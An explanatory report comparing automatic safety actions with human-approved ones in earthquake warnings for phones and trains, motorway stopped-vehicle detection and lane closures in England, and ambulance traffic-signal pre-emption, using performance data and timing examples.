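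Trains on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit network, take about 20 seconds to slow from 70 to 27 mph. At 100 km, with the fastest delivery of the warning, a train would just manage this before the S wave arrived. If a controller took 10 seconds to approve the braking, the train would still be going about 43 mph when the wave arrived. The 30-second approval from the tunnel example would take longer than the whole warning, so the train would still be at full speed when the shaking began.

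A reviewer could add little in that time anyway. The tunnel operator could look at a camera, but a seismologist with five seconds has only the sensor readings that the software has already used. In the decision rule, *d* would be close to zero, and the delay would do almost as much harm as not acting.

### Who gets an alert

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the American system, ShakeAlert, with universities and other partners. Public alerts began in California in October 2019 and in Oregon and Washington in 2021. Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the system has nearly 1,700 stations in those states and also uses data from neighbouring ones.

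Three algorithms analyse the data. EPIC uses the first few seconds of the P wave to estimate where the earthquake started and how large it is. FinDer uses the strength of the shaking to estimate the length of fault that has broken, which matters because a large earthquake can keep growing for many seconds. GFAST-PGD estimates the magnitude from satellite measurements of how far the ground has moved. The system combines their estimates, predicts the shaking at each place and issues a message if the results exceed preset thresholds.

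Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake itself. Intensity measures the shaking at a particular place, and ShakeAlert uses the Modified Mercalli scale, on which 3 is weak, 4 is light and 6 is strong. USGS and the state emergency agencies set the lowest thresholds for phone alerts, and the companies and agencies that deliver them can choose stricter ones. McGuire and colleagues give those in use:

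| Delivery | Minimum magnitude | Area by predicted intensity | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | 4 and above | Sounds a loud alert, with no app needed |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | 3 and above | Shows an alert |
| Android, "Be Aware" | 4.5 | 3 and above | Shows a silent notification |
| Android, "Take Action" | 4.5 | 5 and above | Sounds a loud alert |

Each area extends half a step below its label, so the intensity 3 area includes places where the system expects 2.5.

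Delivery time also varies by system. Many users with an internet connection can receive a message within a second of its publication, while MyShake takes 2 to 5 seconds. Wireless Emergency Alerts have the widest reach, but they took between 4 seconds and tens of seconds in a 2019 test, so they are the most likely to arrive too late.

### How trains slow and who restarts them

BART has used earthquake warnings since 2012. According to BART's *Earthquake Safety*, its server calculates the expected intensity and signals trains to slow down if the intensity is above 4. Trains under automatic control then brake to 27 mph under a standing permission, so no one has to approve the action at the time. Automatic braking helps even when the earthquake is directly under the network and no advance warning is possible, because it still starts sooner than a person could order it.

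Returning to normal speed takes longer and involves several people. BART normally holds trains for at least five minutes in case a larger earthquake follows, except in its tunnel under the bay and its Caldecott tunnel. Control centre staff check the intensity, alarms and damage reports. Drivers then move the trains slowly while watching the track. BART says trains can return to normal speed before the five minutes are up if the earthquake was small. After a large one, the driver either waits for authorisation or takes the train slowly to the next station. Inspectors check the track, and the control centre tells drivers when to resume normal running.

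Restarting too early could send a train onto damaged track, while waiting a few more minutes mainly delays passengers. The reviewer also has better evidence by then, because the shaking is over and people can inspect the rails.

Metrolink, the commuter railway in the Los Angeles area, connects ShakeAlert to its Positive Train Control, a safety system that can stop a train automatically. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that the warning system has covered all Metrolink's own tracks since 2023 and has slowed trains several times. In April 2025 a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in San Diego County halted three trains. Here too, inspectors check the affected track before normal service resumes.

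Japan's high-speed Shinkansen lines use a harsher method. When seismometers along the coast or the railway detect a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts power to the overhead wires and the trains apply their emergency brakes. Railway staff inspect the line before service resumes. No Shinkansen carrying passengers derailed when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan in March 2011, but one derailed at about 200 km/h close to the epicentre of the 2004 Niigata earthquake. A Shinkansen needs more than a minute to stop from full speed, so a train near the source will still be moving fast when the shaking starts.

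### How often the warnings are right, and in time

ShakeAlert rarely warns of earthquakes that don't exist. Lux, Smith and colleagues found in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (2024) that it estimated a magnitude of at least 4.5 for 95 events between October 2019 and September 2023, and that 94 of these were real earthquakes. That is a positive predictive value of 99%, compared with about 18% for the cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen. Seven of the 95 counted as false under the system's own definition, but six of those were real earthquakes that it had placed in the wrong location.

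ShakeAlert misses some earthquakes, mostly at the edges of its sensor network. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports 12 misses in the same period. The system misplaced three earthquakes by more than 100 km, produced no estimate for four others of magnitude 4.5 or more, and underestimated the magnitude of five.

These counts don't show how many people were warned in time. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) uses a better test to examine a separate warning system that detects earthquakes with phones. The test divides the region into squares, weights them by population, and counts an alert as useful only if it arrives before the S wave. An alert outside the intended area counts as false even if the earthquake is real.

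ShakeAlert's results in large earthquakes are mixed. In July 2019, before statewide public alerts began, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in Southern California. McGuire and colleagues report that the system gave no significant warning of strong shaking in the first. In the second, about 25–30% of the places that recorded intensity 6 could have had a usable warning of roughly 5 to 10 seconds. No place that recorded intensity 7 or more could have had a usable warning, even with instant delivery. People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on, so some of the usable warnings would have left barely enough time.

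ShakeAlert performed better in the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, although the earthquake began offshore, with few sensors nearby. The system produced its first estimate after 15 seconds and sent about five million phone alerts. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest possible warnings before strong shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

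There is less evidence on trains. BART's system activated with 8 seconds' warning of the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake in 2014, but no trains were running at 3:20 a.m. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2017) records that trains slowed for a magnitude 4.0 earthquake in Oakland in August 2015, but an earthquake that small was unlikely to derail one. Neither event tested whether slowing down early prevents a derailment. The case for early braking rests mainly on physics. A train at 27 mph has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 70 mph, and it can stop in a much shorter distance if the driver sees damage ahead.

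### Deciding before the earthquake

Since nobody can judge each warning, the important human decisions are about thresholds and tests. USGS put the magnitude 4.5 threshold below the level where damage is likely because the first estimate of a large earthquake is often too low. The Cape Mendocino earthquake looked like a magnitude 5.6 at first. With a threshold of 6, the system would have had to wait for a larger estimate while the S wave kept moving.

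The drawback is that people also get alerts for shaking they barely notice. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits in Northern California triggered phone alerts as far away as Reno, Nevada, because the first estimate was too high. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered, according to Palma's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026). People in Oakland and Berkeley received the alert because the intensity threshold is low, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026).

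Five months later, a magnitude 4.2 earthquake woke many people in Los Angeles, and some wondered why their phones hadn't alerted them. ShakeAlert had detected the earthquake, but no alert went out because the estimated magnitude was below 4.5, according to TV Azteca's *Sismo en Los Ángeles de 4.2* (2026).

McGuire and colleagues think the magnitude threshold could rise to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes, although the first estimate at Cape Mendocino would have exceeded that threshold by only 0.1. They are more cautious about raising the intensity threshold, because waiting for a predicted intensity of 5 instead of 4 leaves much less warning time. Their latest version also includes an "Alert Pause", which balances speed near the epicentre against accuracy farther away. When there are seconds to spare, letting the software improve its estimate is probably a better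 use of them than asking a person.

Testing can introduce mistakes into warning software as well as find them. Before Ridgecrest, the developers tested new versions mostly against small and moderate earthquakes. This helped keep false alerts very rare, but it didn't reveal that the software relied too heavily on EPIC, which uses only the first 4 or 5 seconds of the P wave from each station. Even with perfect data transmission, the system could not have recognised the second Ridgecrest earthquake as a magnitude 7.1. This flaw would have affected alerts for every large earthquake until somebody corrected it, whereas a poor decision by an approving official affects one alert.

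The developers have since added many more large earthquakes to the tests, along with scores that reward long warnings before strong shaking and penalise alerting too widely. In *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* (2023), Böse, Andrews and colleagues proposed adding 25 of their 73 artificial scenarios to the standard tests. People also review ShakeAlert's messages for earthquakes it estimated at magnitude 4.0 or larger, but only afterwards. BART tests its own part of the system every quarter by sending a simulated earthquake to trains in service.

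### The false warning of December 2025

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Some of the phones were in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away. *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* (Lin, 2025) reports that Angie Lux, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on ShakeAlert, said this was the first time the system had done this, after 170 alerts for real earthquakes. The public therefore seems never to have been alerted to the one event in the 2019–2023 count that was not a real earthquake.

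USGS (2026) traced the warning to readings from five stations near the state border. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. Earlier findings had also pointed to a faulty power system at one Nevada station. Lux told Graff that the software should have discarded the bad data but didn't.

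Three of the five stations that reported shaking shared a fault, so the software had perhaps three independent pieces of evidence rather than five, and all of them were wrong. One possible safeguard is to give less weight to stations that share a communications link, though this could delay real warnings in places with few stations.

Accounts of the cancellation differ. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, says it came several minutes after the alert, while SFist (2025) reports that the agency apologized publicly on X at 8:45, 39 minutes after the alert. Hawaii took about as long to correct its missile warning. The delay mattered less for the earthquake alert because anyone who took cover would have noticed within a minute or two that nothing was shaking.

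USGS lists the phone systems that delivered the warning but does not mention trains. BART's trigger threshold is higher than MyShake's, so an earthquake could set off phone alerts in the Bay Area without slowing BART trains.

Officials temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated. Five members of Congress from California asked USGS what safeguards checked unusual readings and whether it was considering more (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026 the agency said it was working on how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. Disconnecting stations is also risky because the system already misses earthquakes most often at the edge of its network.

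In March 2026 the agency's automatic detection system reported several more earthquakes that hadn't happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The phone threshold, set in advance, limited the effect of these faulty detections. The magnitudes were below it, so phones did not sound loud alarms this time.

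A seismologist with a few minutes to review the December warning could probably have stopped it. But delaying every alert by a few minutes would have made the 170 real ones useless. Many of those were for earthquakes that did little damage, so the loss would have come mainly from a few events such as Cape Mendocino.

### What a needless slowdown costs

The usual argument for automatic braking is that slowing a train causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, while failing to slow it before a large earthquake could kill people. This holds even though most slowdowns are unnecessary. A real earthquake may not be dangerous. The magnitude 5 earthquake off Hermosa Beach on 28 November 2026 was the strongest in the Los Angeles–Orange County region for 12 years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Magnitude 5 earthquake brings the strongest shaking in 12 years to SoCal* (2026) reported no immediate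 injuries or structural damage.

Suppose only one slowdown in a hundred comes before shaking that could derail a train, and that waiting for approval would use up the whole warning. Even a perfect reviewer would then prevent 99 needless slowdowns but approve the necessary one too late. Requiring approval would make sense only if the harm prevented by that one slowdown were less than 99 times the harm caused by a needless one. A serious derailment is much worse than 99 delays of a few minutes each.

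Slowing causes this little disruption partly because BART's computers brake gently. They use what BART calls "service" braking, the kind trains use in normal running. In a test that slowed a train from 55 to 27 mph, there were no sudden stops, according to KTVU's *BART train slows during earthquake warning system test*. Emergency braking reduces speed sooner but can throw standing passengers to the floor. A train that stops completely may also end up in a tunnel or on a damaged bridge, where it is harder to evacuate. A railway that uses harder braking therefore has reason to set a higher threshold for triggering it, unless its trains run so fast that gentle braking would achieve little.

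If a false alert slows trains and delays 20,000 passengers by five minutes each, they lose about 1,700 hours in total. That is tolerable once a year, but if it happened every week, managers would be under pressure to raise the threshold or disconnect the system. Trains brake at every alert, but people may stop taking cover after enough alerts without shaking, much as dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have discounted alerts that were usually false.

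The argument is weaker for some of the other actions that organisations can connect to ShakeAlert. The Congressional Research Service lists opening lift doors at the nearest floor, turning traffic signals red, closing bridges, shutting pipeline valves and rerouting power. Opening a lift's doors unnecessarily delays its passengers by a few seconds. But if a utility shuts off gas to a district, workers may have to visit every building to check for leaks and relight appliances, which can take days and leave people without heating.

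Gas companies also have more time to act than railways, because closing a valve can still prevent a fire after a pipe has broken, while a train has to slow down before the shaking. A gas company could use the early warning to alert its staff, then wait for its own sensors to record strong shaking before closing any valves. It might even have time to ask a person before closing a valve that serves thousands of homes.

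## Automatic speed limits and operator-approved lane closures on English motorways

BART's computers slow trains without human approval. One control system on English motorways likewise lowers speed limits automatically when traffic queues, but an operator normally looks at a camera before closing a lane for a broken-down car. While the operator checks, the system shows approaching drivers a milder warning.

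National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, operates the system from regional control rooms. A fast response matters most on "all lane running" motorways, where the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane. A driver in trouble there should stop in an emergency area beside the road, but some can't reach one and stop in a live lane (one open to traffic). According to National Highways' *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles*, a reply to a newspaper article, collisions between moving and stopped vehicles in live lanes are rare but more likely on these motorways than on those with a permanent hard shoulder.

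### Queues and automatic speed limits

The queue system is called Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling (MIDAS). According to the 2023 *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* by the Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that monitors National Highways, its detectors are loops in the road surface or radars on roadside poles. They measure the speed, number and type of passing vehicles, and how much of the time vehicles occupy the detection point. When the readings indicate a queue, the system lowers the speed limits on the signs. Operators see the change and can use cameras to find out what caused it. The system therefore has standing permission to lower the limit whenever traffic queues, and operators review the change afterwards.

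Requiring an operator to approve each lower speed limit would work poorly because a queue can grow backwards into fast traffic. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so if approval took 30 seconds, drivers would travel almost a kilometre towards the queue without a warning. The evidence for lowering the limit is also good, because it comes from the movement of many vehicles. If the lower limit proves unnecessary, most drivers lose only a little time.

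Drivers must obey these limits, which cameras enforce, even though they are set without an operator's approval. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) mentions an anomaly in the speed cameras, identified in 2025, that led to wrongful enforcement action against some drivers. The Department for Transport has ordered an independent investigation.

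### A breakdown, step by step

MIDAS isn't designed to find a single stopped car, and on a quiet road there may be no queue behind the car for it to detect. According to the Office of Rail and Road's 2022 *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, the Highways Agency found between 2010 and 2012 that stopped vehicles would be a greater risk on future all lane running motorways at off-peak times. After trials on the M25 and M62, the agency's successors installed roadside radars that track moving vehicles and raise an alert when one stops. By September 2022, every all lane running motorway then open had this stopped vehicle detection.

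Suppose a car loses power in a live lane. The radar raises an alert, which the control system displays to an operator. The operator acknowledges it, finds the car on a camera and classifies its location as a live lane, an emergency area or elsewhere. National Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades* lists what the operator can then do, including closing one or more lanes with a red X, changing the speed limit and sending a traffic officer. The table compares National Highways' requirements with the latest measurements in the regulator's reports.

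| Step | Requirement | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Radar raises an alert | 20 seconds or less on average | 16.2 seconds on average (2025) |
| Warning message appears | Automatic | 97.1% of alarms changed a sign (2023), time not reported |
| Operator classifies the alert | 95% within 90 seconds | Fewer than 70% within 90 seconds (April–August 2022) |
| Operator sets a red X | Not among the main targets | Not reported |
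| Drivers leave the lane | Not among the main targets | National Highways is developing a way to measure compliance |
| Traffic officer arrives | 10 minutes or less on average | 8 minutes 38 seconds on average (December 2025) |

The table has no measured time for setting the red X, the action that needs approval. The nearest substitute is classification time, but those figures are old and come from a period when false alerts were overwhelming the control rooms, so operators may well be faster now.

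The camera check seems to take only a small part of the 90 seconds. When staff from the Office of Rail and Road visited a control room in 2023, they saw that operators typically turned cameras towards stopped vehicles in a few seconds. The rest of the delay probably comes from waiting for an operator to be free, as in the invented tunnel timeline.

A faster patrol can't replace the red X. If the operator sets the red X 90 seconds after the alert and the traffic officer arrives more than eight minutes after the alert, the red X has to protect the car for about seven minutes.

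### A message first, then the red X

The Office of Rail and Road confirms that an alert for a car stopped in a live lane automatically sets "report of obstruction" on two message signs upstream, so drivers are warned before the operator verifies the incident and sets the red X by hand. The 2026 assessment still describes operators checking a camera before they change the lane signals.

The system has graded autonomy. It can give the mild warning without approval, leaving drivers to decide how to react, but it needs an operator's approval to close a lane. If no operator responds before the request times out, the lane stays open.

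The two stages can be more than a minute apart. Suppose the nearest sign is a kilometre before the stopped car, so a driver at 70 mph takes 32 seconds to get from the sign to the car. All times below start when the car stops and assume that the signs change instantly.

| | Message | Red X, operator takes 20 seconds | Red X, operator takes 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or signal changes | 16 seconds | 36 seconds | 106 seconds |
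| First drivers who saw it reach the car | 48 seconds | 68 seconds | 138 seconds |

Even an instant signal would not help drivers who had already passed it. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 13 would reach the stopped car before the first driver who had seen the message. If the operator took 90 seconds to approve the lane closure, another 25 would arrive with only the message to warn them.

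The value of the early message depends on how those 25 drivers respond to it. "Report of obstruction" doesn't tell them which lane to leave. Some may slow down and look ahead, while others may carry on until they see the car. If most slow down, the wait for approval does much less harm than it would without the message. The regulator's figures show how often the message appears, but not how much it changes drivers' speed or choice of lane.

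The message also relies on equipment that fails fairly often. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, compared 1,719 alarms with the sign records from two control rooms over two days in July 2023 and found that 49 of the alarms had not changed a sign. It also reported that message signs were available 89.1% of the time in December 2025, against a target of 95%. National Highways uses two signs partly so that one can still show the message if the other fails. If the signs failed independently, both would be unavailable about 1% of the time, but one power cut can disable several devices. In June 2025 an unplanned power cut affected the radar, cameras, signs and signals along about 1.3 km of the M25, and the outage lasted more than 33 hours. National Highways lowered the speed limit and sent patrols instead.

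### How well the radar finds stopped vehicles

National Highways tests each stretch of motorway by comparing the radar's alerts with 24 hours of camera footage. The 2024 results come from the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in 2025.

| Results reported for | Stretches tested | Stopped vehicles detected | False alerts, as a share of all alerts | Average time to detect | Detected vehicles found within 20 seconds |
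|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | At least 80% | Below 15% | 20 seconds or less | – |
| 2022 | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 seconds | – |
| 2023 | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds | 92% |
| 2024 | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds | 91% |
| 2025 | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds | 88% |

Part of the large change between 2022 and 2023 comes from a new way of counting. National Highways improved the software, partly by filtering out alerts for vehicles in queues. It also stopped counting alerts from outside the area that the radar is meant to cover, and alerts that the footage could not fully verify. To separate the two effects, it used both counting methods on three stretches of motorway, before and after the software change. The system's detection, false alerts and speed all improved under both methods, so the improvement was real, though nobody repeated the comparison on the other motorways.

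Measured detection has been slightly slower and less complete since 2023, but this may not reflect a real decline, because roadworks left only 12 stretches to test in 2024. Small samples also make the local results erratic. On one stretch of the M1 in 2025, the radar took 47.5 seconds on average to detect a vehicle, based on only 13 detected vehicles.

The 16.2-second average can also make the radar seem more effective than it is, because it covers only the vehicles that the radar detected. In the 2025 tests, the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, 88% of them within 20 seconds. So about three in four of all stopped vehicles triggered an alert within 20 seconds, and about one in seven triggered none.

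Faster approval would make no difference for the vehicles that automatic detection misses. An operator has to learn about them from a telephone call, a camera or the queue behind them. Research for CEDR, the association of European road authorities, found that reporting is more complex without automatic detection because it involves several people, procedures and technologies.

The 20-second target was a compromise. National Highways told the regulator that it had based the requirements partly on what the technology could do, and that detecting more vehicles would have taken longer. Developers of earthquake warnings also have to choose between an earlier estimate and a more accurate one.

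### How false alerts add to operators' work

At the 2022 rate, operators had to check about four alerts to find one that the tests counted as true, while at the 2025 rate, 19 of every 20 alerts count as true. Some of the alerts counted as false in 2022 were for vehicles that had stopped but needed no help, for example because they had already driven off, but an operator still had to look at a camera to find that out.

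The alerts also came in bursts. National Highways described short incidents of what it called "mirroring", which could generate hundreds of alerts and overwhelm operators. If 100 alerts arrived together and one operator needed 15 seconds to check each, the last check would finish 25 minutes later, and a real breakdown could be anywhere in the list. The Office of Rail and Road warned that this extra work could cause operators to miss real alerts, and that false alerts could reduce operators' and drivers' confidence in the system.

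MIDAS helps to prevent such bursts by suppressing stopped-vehicle alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or less. Otherwise, every standing queue could produce a stream of them. The drawback is that some real breakdowns in slow traffic trigger no radar alert, though a serious collision is less likely at those speeds.

The software changes reduced the problem but did not remove it. On one day in July 2023, after the changes, the West Midlands system recorded 760 alarms, or about one every two minutes. Some may have been repeat alarms for the same vehicle, which the software is supposed to show to operators only once. If each alarm took half a minute to deal with, all 760 would have taken more than six hours of an operator's time.

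For operators, the rate of unnecessary alerts is probably higher than 5%. When an alert arrives and the camera is pointing the wrong way, the operator may turn it and find an empty lane, either because the radar was wrong or because a car stopped briefly and left. The tests exclude such alerts as unverified. On one stretch of the M1 in 2025, 294 of 374 alerts were unverified. National Highways has found that the radar detects unverified stops about as well as verified ones, but this doesn't show how many alerts were raised when no vehicle had stopped.

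The regulator said in 2022 that slow classification was less critical than poor detection and did not directly affect the technology's safety improvements. This is hard to accept when a car has stopped in a live lane, because an operator must approve the red X before it appears. IBI Group's *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (2016), a report on an early trial, had taken a different view, estimating that the benefits of a 20 km scheme would be 1.42 times its costs, but only if control rooms had the staff to respond promptly to alerts. It also proposed giving these alerts a distinct sound so that operators could tell them from other alarms.

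### The case for closing the lane automatically

An automatic red X would remove the wait for an operator. In the example above, a driver who had seen the signal would reach the car after 48 seconds instead of 138. The benefit would be greatest at busy times, when one operator has several alerts to handle.

The drop in false alerts has also made automatic closure more plausible. If the 2025 rate applied to live lanes, about five in every 100 automatic closures would be for vehicles that weren't there, compared with about 75 at the 2022 rate. In the hypothetical lane-closure calculation, approval was never worthwhile once 95% of proposals were right, and a false-alert rate of 5% seems to put the motorway system exactly at that threshold.

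But probably fewer than 95% of closures would be right, because of the unverified alerts and because many vehicles soon leave. In National Highways' study of 1,089 stops, 76% lasted five minutes or less. Most of the stops were in emergency areas, though, where no lane needs closing. Stops in live lanes were more often emergencies (64%, compared with 42% in emergency areas), so vehicles in live lanes may be less likely to drive away.

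A brief stop is also not a reason to leave the lane open, because the occupants are in danger until the car moves off. On the M20, more than half of the verified stops outside queues lasted less than 135 seconds. If approval had taken 90 seconds, most of these vehicles would have left before a driver who had seen the red X could reach them.

National Highways estimates that the detection service reduces the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 57.8% based on its 2024 test results, or 60.5% based on those from 2023. These estimates come from a model of the sequence of events, not a count of collisions. They cover the service as a whole, so they can't show how much further an automatic red X would reduce the risk.

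Official investigations don't settle the matter either. A parliamentary committee's inquiry in 2021 led to 151 more emergency areas and to the regulator's yearly review of the detection system. In response to a coroner's report on preventing future deaths, National Highways pointed to a £900 million programme that includes more places to stop and technology to detect stopped vehicles. More emergency areas should reduce the number of cars stranded in live lanes, but they don't shorten the wait for a red X when a car is stranded in one.

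### The case for checking first

A red X requires everyone in the lane to move over, which in heavy traffic means merging into smaller gaps, and some drivers will brake suddenly. A needless closure can therefore cause the kind of collision that closures are meant to prevent. A lower speed limit is gentler because all the lanes can slow together. The operator also uses the camera to confirm which lanes are blocked, because a red X over the wrong lane would send drivers towards the car.

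Repeated needless closures could also make drivers slower to obey a red X. A driver who leaves a closed lane, sees that it is empty and watches others speed past may take longer to move over next time. A signal that appears 90 seconds earlier could therefore protect a stopped car less well than a later one that drivers trust. There is little evidence on this. In 2025 National Highways was still working out how to combine signal records with traffic data to measure how many drivers obey.

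Most false alerts trigger the message but not the red X, which helps to preserve drivers' respect for the red X. If the radar is wrong, drivers see an unnecessary "report of obstruction", but the operator can keep the lane open. Drivers may come to ignore the message, as they had reason to when most alerts were false, and still respect the red X. The message would then give little protection during the operator's check, so the two-stage design still needs an accurate radar.

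Checking also requires working cameras. On 2 April 2025, a three-and-a-half-hour system failure affected National Highways' cameras across the country, except in two tunnels. The company again responded with lower speeds and more patrols. An operator who can't see the lane can add little to the radar's evidence, so waiting for a visual check during such a failure could leave a stranded car unprotected for no benefit.

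### Ways to shorten the wait

National Highways could let the radar lower the speed limit as well as set the message. MIDAS already changes limits without approval. Drivers would have more time to see the stopped car, and a car at 50 mph has about half the kinetic energy it has at 70 mph. The operator would still decide whether to close the lane, so a false alert would slow traffic needlessly but would not force anyone to merge.

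A second source of evidence might make automatic closure safer. In another study for CEDR, researchers combined two sources of data on stopped vehicles and found that each missed vehicles that the other detected. Using both would have found more vehicles and produced fewer false alerts than using one. The second source could be the cameras. National Highways has tested software that finds stopped vehicles in recorded footage, and in 2023 it planned to explore using this alongside the radar in live operation. By 2025 it was still investigating the software as a way to extend its performance tests. A system using both could close a lane automatically only when the radar and the camera agree, and leave other cases to an operator.

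With a veto window, the system would set the red X after, for example, 90 seconds unless an operator had already dealt with the alert. In 2022, about 30 in every 100 alerts would have reached that limit. If these were false as often as the rest, and all concerned live lanes, the system would have closed a lane needlessly about 22 times. At the 2025 rate of false alerts, the same 30 would lead to one or two needless closures.

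## Traffic signal changes authorised in advance

An ambulance can request a green light before it reaches a junction. Where a city has installed emergency-vehicle pre-emption, the signal controller (the computer that runs the lights) grants the request without human approval. As with the automatic speed limits on English motorways, people authorise the change in advance. Engineers decide which vehicles can make requests and what the controller must do before it changes the lights. Transport agencies in Dallas and San Diego also agreed in advance on plans for responding to freeway incidents with signals, signs and diversions along a whole corridor, but people often still had to accept each plan.

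### How an ambulance gets a green light

The request usually travels by radio or as a coded flash of light. The controller checks that the vehicle is authorised to make the request and identifies which road it is on. If the cross street has a green light, the controller first gives pedestrians time to finish crossing. It then shows the cross street a yellow light, followed by a second or two of red in every direction so that the last cars can leave the junction. The ambulance gets its green light only after these steps. The controller returns to its normal sequence once the ambulance has passed or a maximum time has run out.

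Suppose an ambulance travelling at 50 km/h sends its request 400 metres from a junction, just as someone starts crossing the road ahead of it. The road is 14 metres wide, so a person walking at 1.2 metres a second needs about 12 seconds to cross. The other times in this example are invented.

| Event | Seconds after the request | Ambulance's distance from the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sends the request | 0 | 400 m |
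| Controller accepts it and starts the pedestrian clearance time | 1 | 386 m |
| Cross street gets a yellow light | 13 | 219 m |
| All directions get a red light | 17 | 164 m |
| Ambulance gets a green light | 19 | 136 m |
| Driver would have to start braking for a red light | 25 | 53 m |
| Ambulance reaches the junction | 29 | 0 m |

The light turns green six seconds before the driver would have to brake, so an approval step could take six seconds at most. With the 30-second approval from the tunnel example, the ambulance would have to send its request from about 740 metres away instead of 320, and at that distance it might not have turned onto that road yet.

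Cars waiting at the light reduce the margin further because they need time to move off. A green light doesn't help if a stopped robotaxi or another obstacle is blocking the lane.

### What a request can't override

Drivers on the cross street who are too close to stop need the yellow light, however urgent the ambulance's call is. American signal rules therefore forbid a controller to shorten the yellow light or the all-red period for pre-emption, but they allow it to cut the pedestrian time.

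In the example, skipping the pedestrian time would turn the light green after 7 seconds instead of 19, when the pedestrian would be only a little over halfway across. The ambulance would still be 300 metres away, so the danger would come from drivers waiting at the line, who would see the same green light. A city that detects ambulances earlier can keep the full pedestrian time and still have the light green when they arrive.

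The controller can't give green lights to two emergency vehicles on crossing roads at the same time. It needs a rule for which goes first, and the second crew has to know that its request has failed.

### What a human check would add

If a needless pre-emption makes 20 drivers wait 30 seconds longer, they lose ten minutes in total. If one request in 20 were needless and an operator caught every one, requiring approval would save those ten minutes but delay 19 ambulances. Few people would accept that, and dispatch software can usually confirm without an operator that an ambulance is on an urgent call.

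Frequent pre-emption requests can do more harm, because they also upset the timing between neighbouring junctions. The Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, a set of sample statements for agencies buying new signals, lists quicker recovery from pre-emption as an improvement an agency might want. These are templates, so they don't measure how long the disruption lasts.

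The benefit to the ambulance is also harder to measure than the timeline suggests. A crew using its siren can often edge through a red light, in which case pre-emption saves only the extra time that edging through takes. Some of the benefit also comes from avoiding crashes. In a before-and-after comparison of journey times, lighter traffic could look like an effect of pre-emption. A city could get a fairer estimate by switching the system on and off at randomly chosen junctions, but it would have to withhold green lights from some ambulances.

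### Letting a computer check the request

Signal changes still need authorisation when no human approves them, because someone could use a fake transmitter to get green lights or tamper with the roadside equipment. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a computer could make the security checks before a vehicle arrived. They simulated the vehicle and the junction but used real security hardware.

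When the simulated vehicle comes within a set distance, a small device representing its on-board unit sends an identifying address and a digital fingerprint of its software. A roadside computer compares both with a list of registered vehicles. It then looks up the latest evidence that its own software is unaltered, because a compromised roadside computer could grant any request.

The system uses fresh details about the vehicle each time, but it renews its evidence about the roadside computer only every two seconds and tolerates gaps of up to ten seconds.

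#### The deadline and the age limit

Nikou and colleagues set the deadline by dividing the vehicle's distance by its speed. The deadline is 10.8 seconds for a vehicle 150 metres away at 50 km/h, and 0.65 seconds for one 20 metres away at 110 km/h. They required the evidence to be no older than the deadline when the computer made its decision, so evidence that is two seconds old is acceptable for the first vehicle but not the second.

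In 50 trials without extra network traffic, the whole exchange took 0.42 seconds on average and 0.62 seconds at most. Looking up the integrity evidence took about 0.03 seconds of this. When the researchers flooded the network with messages, the average over seven trials rose to 0.54 seconds, and the slowest trial took 0.66 seconds, just longer than the shortest deadline.

The table gives the shortest distance at which at least 95% of the measured delays would have met both limits.

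| Age of the evidence when the request is made | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
| 2 seconds | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 10 seconds | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

The researchers calculated whether the system could authorise a signal change in each of 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. It could do so in 46 when evidence was renewed every two seconds, and in 24 when it was renewed every ten seconds. When every decision took five times as long and evidence was still renewed every two seconds, the number was 27. An agency can change the renewal interval in its settings, whereas faster decisions may require new equipment.

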